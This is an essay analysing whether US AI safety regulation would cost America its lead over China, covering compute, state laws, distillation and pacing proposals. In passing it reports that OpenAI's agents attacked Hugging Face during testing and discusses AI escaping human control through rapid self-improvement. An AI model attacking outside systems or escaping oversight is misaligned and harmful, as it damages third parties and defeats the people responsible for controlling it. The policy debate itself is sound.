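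If AI progress plateaued, followers could catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop them. The effect of hardware limits is less clear. If a shortage of chips holds research back, AI takes off more slowly, but the country with the most chips keeps its lead for longer. China is building power stations quickly and could benefit if electricity becomes scarcer than chips.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers recursive self-improvement plausible with today's systems but argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. So nobody can safely rule out that a small lead will become decisive, although this has not been shown.

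### Decisive advantage and the nuclear deterrent

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case of a lead in AI a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could give a superpower such an advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying is the country's best option even after rivals react. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other three.

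Mateusz also argues that a country can be much stronger than its opponents and still fail to impose its will on them. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. If he is right, there is a limit to what a country can gain by leading in AI. His argument is less reassuring to a country that fears falling behind, because Vietnam suffered terribly in a war it won.

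The history of nuclear weapons is another reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. According to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese developers would probably follow closely if American ones built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The American monopoly would then end, as the nuclear one did, unless it gave the United States a decisive advantage immediately.

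Nuclear weapons also make it harder for either country to dominate. As Goldstein and Salib explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), deterrence worked in the Cold War because an attacker could expect the defender to destroy it in a second strike. To escape that threat, the country ahead in AI would have to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons, prevent their launch, or shoot them down in flight.

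Some analysts think superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that it might locate submarines and mobile launchers or design a missile defence that stops every missile. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, considers a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues also report a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so they would be hard to disrupt by hacking.

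Fearon's side has the stronger argument if a lead in models lasts only months. The leader would have to build the new sensors and interceptors in large numbers, and its attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. The argument is weaker if AI speeds up manufacturing as much as research. Rendall and colleagues caution that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

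The United States has a larger nuclear arsenal than China, so its deterrent also counts against the worst fears about a Chinese lead. Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, but he needs to explain how China would overcome that deterrent. He could fairly reply that deterrence doesn't prevent many lesser harms, since no president would threaten nuclear war over a hacked power grid or a lost export market.

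### What a Chinese lead would bring

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI worry about repression inside China and coercion outside it. As an example of the repression, Anthropic points to Xinjiang, a region in western China where security agencies have systematically used facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. It adds that China's exports of such technology have helped rulers in other countries stifle dissent.

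This is good evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI, but it does little to show which country has to be ahead. China built the system in Xinjiang without leading the world in AI, and a model six months behind the best is usually good enough for a police force. American deregulation would not keep such a model from China, and if Arbel and Tokson are right that a faster leader speeds up its followers, China might even get it sooner. The case for export controls is stronger, because they aim to reduce what China can build.

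Coercion abroad depends more on who is ahead. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would leave the party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", and gave AI-driven drones as an example. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not say which abilities China would lead in, by how much, for how long, or why the democracies' defences would fail.

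The best-documented benefit of a short lead is in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in the web browser than in all of 2025. This supports Anthropic's warning about a Chinese company building such a model first, because a few months can matter a great deal, at least for one ability at one time. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number of fixes. The benefit also came partly from restraint, because Anthropic used some of its lead to give the model to selected partners before any wider release.

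Alexander doubts it would matter much which government controlled a superintelligence. He argues that the party put people in camps because it feared revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with such power. This is not very reassuring, because governments also persecute people out of ideology, and a ruler whom nobody can remove never has to correct a mistake.

Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but Bauschard makes the stronger objection that he assumes the same systems would stay obedient to the Chinese state. Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects AI to leap ahead overnight also expects disaster, because nobody would have time to check each version before it built the next. Ord likewise thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the safety research meant to deal with them. Defenders of the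 argument from rivalry who rely on self-improvement to make the lead decisive therefore cannot also agree with Sacks that the danger safety rules address is small.

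## How much regulation slows AI developers

The second premise of the argument from rivalry is that regulation slows AI developers appreciably. A rule can slow a company by diverting money and staff, or by making it wait. The largest AI companies can afford large expenses, but they cannot make up for lost time by spending more. The frontier AI laws that American states have passed so far cost companies money but cause almost no delay.

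### What the main laws require

California acted first, with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, models with very large amounts of compute. According to the bill summary hosted by CalMatters, the biggest of these companies must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", which is their plan for managing catastrophic risks.

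California requires large developers to publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and any part outsiders played. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that this information can go into a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law does not require them to wait for permission before releasing a model. Earlier California proposals would also have required outside audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch", according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

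New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the burden could grow without another vote in the legislature.

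Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds an audit requirement but is otherwise very similar to the other two laws, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance annually, which doesn't hold up a release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just reaches the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

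The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, including American ones. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Separate, heavier duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay mainly helps companies that build or use AI for those purposes and does much less for developers of general-purpose models.

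### What compliance costs

Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which would mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic abilities and report the results to the government.

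He started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that already run such tests, and guessed that their budgets were $5 million and $15 million a year. Since companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself. He expected the training of GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. The tests would therefore add very little:

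$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%

$25 million ÷ $75 billion = 0.03%

People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested multiplying his figure by ten, to 1% of the cost of training. He then added perhaps another 1% for the rules safety advocates might ask for next, which would require outside audits and technology for checking where advanced chips are.

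Alexander put the American advantage in compute over China at about ten to one. If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less of it, and the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 to one. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2% rise in cost shortens the lead by ln(1.02) ÷ ln(10), or about 0.9%, which is roughly three to six days.

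| Rise in training cost | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 15 to 30 days |
| 50% | 6.7 to 1 | 2 to 4 months |

Alexander considers these losses trivial compared with the effect of chip exports. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

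His inputs are rough. If a frontier model costs $2.5 billion to train instead of $25 billion, the tests alone add 1%, and his tenfold allowance brings the total to 10%. Even that would delay the United States by less than about a month. The burden is heavier for a company at the $500 million threshold, since $25 million is 5% of its annual revenue, but a company of that size probably isn't keeping the United States ahead.

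Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought the estimate far too low. One objected that checking the location of chips would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres, which would cost much more than 1%. The objection is fair, since Alexander had admitted that he didn't know the details. But the United States wants location checks anyway, because they make smuggling harder. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A safety law that required the same checks would add little to the cost.

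Another reader pointed out that Alexander had left out a common demand of safety advocates, a limit on the compute a company may use to train one model. Such a limit burdens a company more as it acquires more chips. This is true, but a compute limit is meant to slow the growth of capabilities, whereas Alexander was estimating the burden of rules with other purposes.

A more basic limitation of the calculation is that it measures everything in money. A rule may cost a company almost nothing to obey and still delay the release of a finished model by three months. Alexander's 1% includes some delay, but only as much as his contacts expected from rules that require no approval.

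Alexander also argues that safety rules might help the United States. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. If better security stops one theft by a Chinese competitor, it could save far more than a few days of lead. He adds that modest rules now might prevent a small disaster that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher ones. Both benefits are hard to measure, but they are reasons not to treat compliance as a pure loss.

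### What other industries and Europe suggest

Europe is the usual counterexample. One of Alexander's readers wrote that the EU had promised its AI Act would make Europe more competitive, and that many people now blame the act for the weakness of the European AI industry. Another asked for evidence that the act was responsible, rather than the problems that hold back European technology companies in general. It is hard to blame the act for most of the gap, because its first duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already well ahead. However, investors could have been reacting to the draft since 2021.

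The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has been in effect since May 2018, so it has a longer record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. It estimated that the EU had about 18% fewer venture deals a week, and that the average deal raised about 40% less.

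These are large effects. The comparison with other countries makes it unlikely that a worldwide fall in investment explains the second result. But that comparison covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly officials would enforce the law. The study of apps has no equally clear comparison, because Google's store serves the whole world. Some of the lost apps may also have depended on collecting data that users would rather have kept private.

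The legal scholar Anu Bradford disputes the broader conclusion that digital regulation explains why Europe trails the United States. According to Abiri's summary of her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she accepts that such rules impose real costs, especially on smaller companies, but attributes the gap much more to Europe's small and divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

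Bradford and the GDPR's critics can both be right, because a law can drive out many small apps without being the main reason Europe has no equivalent of Google. The GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, even one-person app developers, while the main duties in the American frontier laws fall on a handful of very large companies. So the GDPR studies are good evidence about laws that reach small companies but much weaker evidence about SB 53.

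Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. Some of his evidence comes from regulatory sandboxes, in which financial companies test new products under official supervision. A study he cites from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, found that companies that joined the British sandbox raised 15% more money and were 50% more likely to raise any. He also reports, in a revised version of his article, that companies that completed their tests successfully attracted 6.6 times as much later investment as companies outside the sandbox.

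But financial companies in Britain need authorisation whether or not they join the sandbox. The results therefore show that a helpful regulator is better for business than a slow one, but not how either compares with no regulation. The 6.6 figure is also a poor measure of the sandbox's effect, because officials choose who may enter and the companies that succeed in testing were probably more promising to begin with.

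Abiri's evidence from AI is weaker. An earlier version of the article said that 67% of companies in a pilot programme found that a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had streamlined their internal reviews. In the same passage of the revised version, Abiri instead cites IBM, which reported that common standards for recording where data comes from had cut the time it needed to clear data for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. The revision also presents a remark about the NIST framework as Abiri's own analogy, though the earlier version attributed it to Bradford. Both examples involve standards that companies chose to adopt. They show that a good procedure can save time, but companies have an obvious reason to choose procedures that save time, and they have no such choice when a law imposes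 one.

Abiri also relies on the Porter hypothesis, the business scholar Michael Porter's argument that well-designed environmental rules can prompt enough innovation to offset the cost of obeying them. Abiri says an analysis of 58 international studies confirms that such rules "consistently drive innovation", and he credits California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. Another review he cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, is more cautious, concluding that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies.

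That is somewhat reassuring for people who fear regulation, but it doesn't show that the benefits of regulation offset its costs. Companies also tend to innovate in the direction a rule pushes them. Emissions rules, for example, led carmakers to build better electric cars. AI safety rules would presumably lead to better tests and stronger security, but these improvements would help the United States compete with China only if they made models more useful or harder to steal.

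### Differing state laws and small companies

Even people who accept some regulation often object to different rules in every state. David Sacks said "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" was putting the American lead at risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but to leave them free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

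By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI safety laws, but law firms disagreed about how unified the rules were. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described "an emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described "essentially a national framework". The second description seems closer, since a company that writes a framework for California can use most of it in New York and Illinois. Companies also have good reason to follow the same rules nationwide, because lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois.

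Differing laws do harm when a company cannot obey all of them. On 1 December 2026 Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He also feared that states would define AI products differently. He said these problems hurt small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

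Schruers is right about small businesses, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a company must spend $200,000 on lawyers to understand a new law. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10% for one that earns $2 million. But his complaint applies less to frontier safety laws, because their heaviest duties fall only on companies with large revenues. The laws that burden small companies are mostly about privacy, children and particular uses of AI.

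Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was on the same panel. A year earlier, he had written in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that there was "no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws". That doesn't quite answer the complaint, because a company can comply with every state's law and still lose time doing it. But defenders of the argument from rivalry have not shown how much time companies lose.

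A single national law would not necessarily be lighter than state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. It also required audits of large developers every six months, twice as often as Illinois does, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

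By late November, Trahan was rewriting a later, narrower bill to override only state laws weaker than itself, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. Butler has asked for something similar. Under Trahan's new version, companies would still have to follow any stricter state law, so it would reduce but not end the variety that Schruers complains about.

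### Rules that could affect the lead

Requiring AI developers to publish plans, test results and incident reports slows them too little to affect competition between the United States and China. The same is true of mandatory testing and audits if developers can keep working during them. Audits could slow developers enough to matter if a law required an auditor's approval before each release and there were too few qualified auditors, because companies would have to wait their turn.

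The cost of liability is harder to estimate because it depends on future lawsuits. Abiri argues that uncertain liability can paralyse companies. If so, clear rules could speed them up by defining reasonable care in advance. A new safety law that merely leaves ordinary tort law in force does not slow developers further, but a law that made them pay for every crime committed with their models could. The White House has asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct.

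The argument from rivalry is strongest against requiring approval before release. Abiri cites the Food and Drug Administration as a success because its median time for approving a drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012, which shows that a regulator can become much faster. But 9.9 months is still longer than the lead of six to nine months that Sacks says the United States has over China. If approving AI models took that long, Chinese companies could have time to catch up, at least with the models that Americans could buy and use.

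China has tried something similar. Its rules on generative AI have required security assessments since 2023, and Abiri reports that they delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most of the leading Chinese models got through within weeks. So the delay depends heavily on how prepared the regulator is, and the first companies to apply are likely to wait longest. A country with a small lead would have good reason to hire examiners and settle the tests before making approval compulsory.

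Rules for particular uses of AI can also be burdensome, but they slow adoption more than research. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI in important decisions to assess the risk of discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks rules like these could matter more than safety rules because China hopes to win by applying AI widely, even with slightly worse models. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain most from a technology by spreading it through the economy, the concern is serious.

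That concern applies to laws like Colorado's original act, however, which the state replaced in May 2026 with a version based on notices that dropped many of the testing requirements. The Texas law that took effect the same year is also fairly light. It requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public, and it bans the development of AI that encourages suicide, violence or crime, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). A hospital can post a notice without delaying its use of AI, whereas having to assess every system yearly might lead a small clinic not to use AI at all.

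## Whether China would overtake a United States that slowed down

Some rules are meant to slow frontier AI, and the low cost of complying with California's law doesn't justify those rules. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the fear that if the United States paused and China didn't, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and eventually surpass them. The danger from AI that escapes human control would remain, but it would come from Chinese models. Whether this would happen depends on the size of the slowdown and on how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones closely.

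### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and measures the time since the best American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The estimate is the average of these daily gaps, which ranged from four to 14 months. The gap reached 14 months because no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024.

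scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap, because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The argument from rivalry depends on the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure, because it depends on what both countries do next. If the follower has been learning from the leader and the leader slows down, catching up could take longer than the backward-looking gap suggests.

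Release dates also make the American lead look shorter than it probably is. According to an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. Its author adds two months to the American lead to account for this, based on a personal estimate.

Measurements from 2026 disagree about whether the gap is growing. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country had lagged closed ones by four months on average. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index suggested China had largely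 erased the American advantage in quality.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the opposite conclusion, judging that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautioned that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and noted that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement, because DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

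By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed more likely to grow than shrink. Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and American companies had made their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change of method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing. Most of these estimates put the American lead at four to nine months, and none puts China ahead.

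China does have other advantages. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that of the three critical resources for AI (energy, talent and compute), China meaningfully lagged only in compute. Chinese companies also let anyone download most of their best models, which has made the models popular even in the United States, according to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

Such advantages help a country spread AI through its economy. To overtake the United States at the frontier, China would have to turn them into better models. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that it could do so during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips and memory, which electricity can't replace. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated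 AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The trend among newer graduates may be less favourable to the United States, since 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share of top researchers who studied in China stay there to work.

### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk calls the benefits of being close behind "drafting", after the way racing cyclists save energy by riding close behind another rider. A company that drafts can train on a stronger model's outputs, copy methods that others have shown to work, steal secrets, and buy specialised training data for far less by waiting a few months. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public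 information.

The best-documented way for trailing AI developers to benefit from a leader's work is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models, but according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use with Beijing's encouragement. But distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

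The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute's estimate for distillation is based on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. Subtracting it leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measures.

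Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings of compute. Each doubling is therefore worth

13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.

Distillation recovers two doublings' worth, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the compute advantage. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to one. That is 2.4 doublings, which at 3.25 months each implies a lead of 7.8 months. Compute would then account for almost exactly the gap that Epoch measures, and distillation would be worth only about a month. The Federal Reserve counted the compute in whole countries, while the Institute for Progress compared leading companies, so both ratios could be correct. The 16-to-one ratio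 seems the better guide to a contest between leading companies, but 6.5 months is only a rough estimate.

Researchers also disagree about how well distillation works. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls its benefits "very jagged" because it can massively improve a skill that a company has no system for training but help much less elsewhere. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, training on a stronger model's answers doesn't always improve a model, and those answers may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions.

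Some advocates of strong competition with China think the effect is even larger than 6.5 months. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the American lead might be "far larger than seven months" without distillation. Its reason is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, which fits a regular cycle of copying and releasing better than independent invention. This is weak evidence, because the lag would also stay constant if both countries' compute grew at the same rate.

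### What limits on American compute would cost

ChinaTalk examines two ways the United States might slow down without an agreement with China. One is to restrict what goes into a model, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. It concludes that these limits would erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

The arithmetic above supports that conclusion for moderate limits on compute. If the United States halved the compute its companies could use, it would give up one doubling, or about 3.25 months. The table extends the calculation to larger cuts.

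| American compute allowed | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.25 months | none | 1.6 months |

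Distillation probably recovers less when the leader is less far ahead, because the follower has less to learn from the leader's models. Distillation alone can hardly put China ahead, since a company gains little from imitating a model no better than its own. The United States would have to give up fifteen sixteenths of its compute to lose its entire compute advantage over China.

These figures assume that a doubling of compute is worth the same number of months at every scale, that the cut happens once, and that compute in both countries then grows at the same rate. If a fixed cap instead kept American compute level while China's doubled annually, the United States would lose a further 3.25 months each year.

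Chinese chips will matter more the longer a slowdown lasts. They are catching up on paper, but Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Chinese-made memory is also scarce, and 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei could use it in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. But DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, so limits on US development that look acceptable for one year may be too risky if they last five.

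Recursive self-improvement is a more serious problem for the calculation. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, have said their models already speed up their research. If American law restricted automated research and Chinese companies automated theirs as fast as they could, the past relationship between compute and progress might stop holding. China would start at a disadvantage because it has weaker models and far fewer chips to run them on. But ChinaTalk finds that China has gained the most from following American companies, and come closest to matching them, in coding by AI agents, and AI research is mostly software work. The risk of a long American ban on automated research is therefore higher than the risk the table suggests for a limit on compute.

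If the United States completely halted AI development, it would lose its lead within about a year. Chinese models would reach the present American level in roughly 6.5 months if Chinese companies kept up their speed without new American models to copy. It might take 13 months if they could progress only as fast as their own compute allowed. In both cases Chinese models would then move ahead, so the premise that China would overtake the United States holds for a long unilateral halt.

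### What delaying releases would do

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building new models but must hold them back for longer while testers look for dangers. ChinaTalk doesn't call this pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. It expects the delay to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

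Suppose OpenAI releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months after the release. The Chinese company is nine months behind, counting from when OpenAI finished the model. Now suppose OpenAI holds the model for eight months before releasing it. If the Chinese company relies completely on released models, it still needs seven months from the release and ends up 15 months behind. If it doesn't need American models at all, it is still nine months behind and matches the model one month after the release. The delay doesn't reduce OpenAI's true lead in either case, but customers who compare the models on sale could see a gap of as little as one month.

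A smaller gap between American and Chinese products on the market would hurt American companies. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue but argues that it would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. American users would also wait longer for useful abilities, including finding and fixing security flaws, unless developers gave some users early access.

Delaying releases also does not reduce the danger from AI systems while they are still inside the companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. ChinaTalk suggests combining delayed releases with limits on inputs, which would reduce some of this danger but also shrink the United States' lead.

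American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies. The companies now hide their models' full reasoning, but customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so competitors can still train on those.

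If these defences worked, the United States might begin a slowdown with a lead of 13 months instead of 6.5, but the slowdown would no longer hold Chinese companies back by leaving them less to copy. A supporter of pacing therefore can't count the same 6.5 months both as an addition to the lead and as a delay that the slowdown would cause in China.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far the United States can slow down. He wrote in September, in a passage Qian quotes, that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

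Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law might forbid such an agreement, so he asked for an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Third, there would be coordination with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei would not delay the first two steps to find out whether China would restrain itself.

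In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable. In November, he said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China keeps its speed, the United States loses a month of lead for each month it gains for safety work. American companies that progressed at half speed for two years would gain one year and lose 12 months of lead, which is all of it even on his higher figure. So the United States could gain the time he wants and keep its lead only if China also slowed down, by choice, for lack of chips or because it had fewer new models to copy.

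That is why he combines pacing with export controls and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are in tension but not contradictory, because pacing slows America while the other measures are meant to slow China.

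Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Government agencies or outside bodies test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.
5. The law blocks models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

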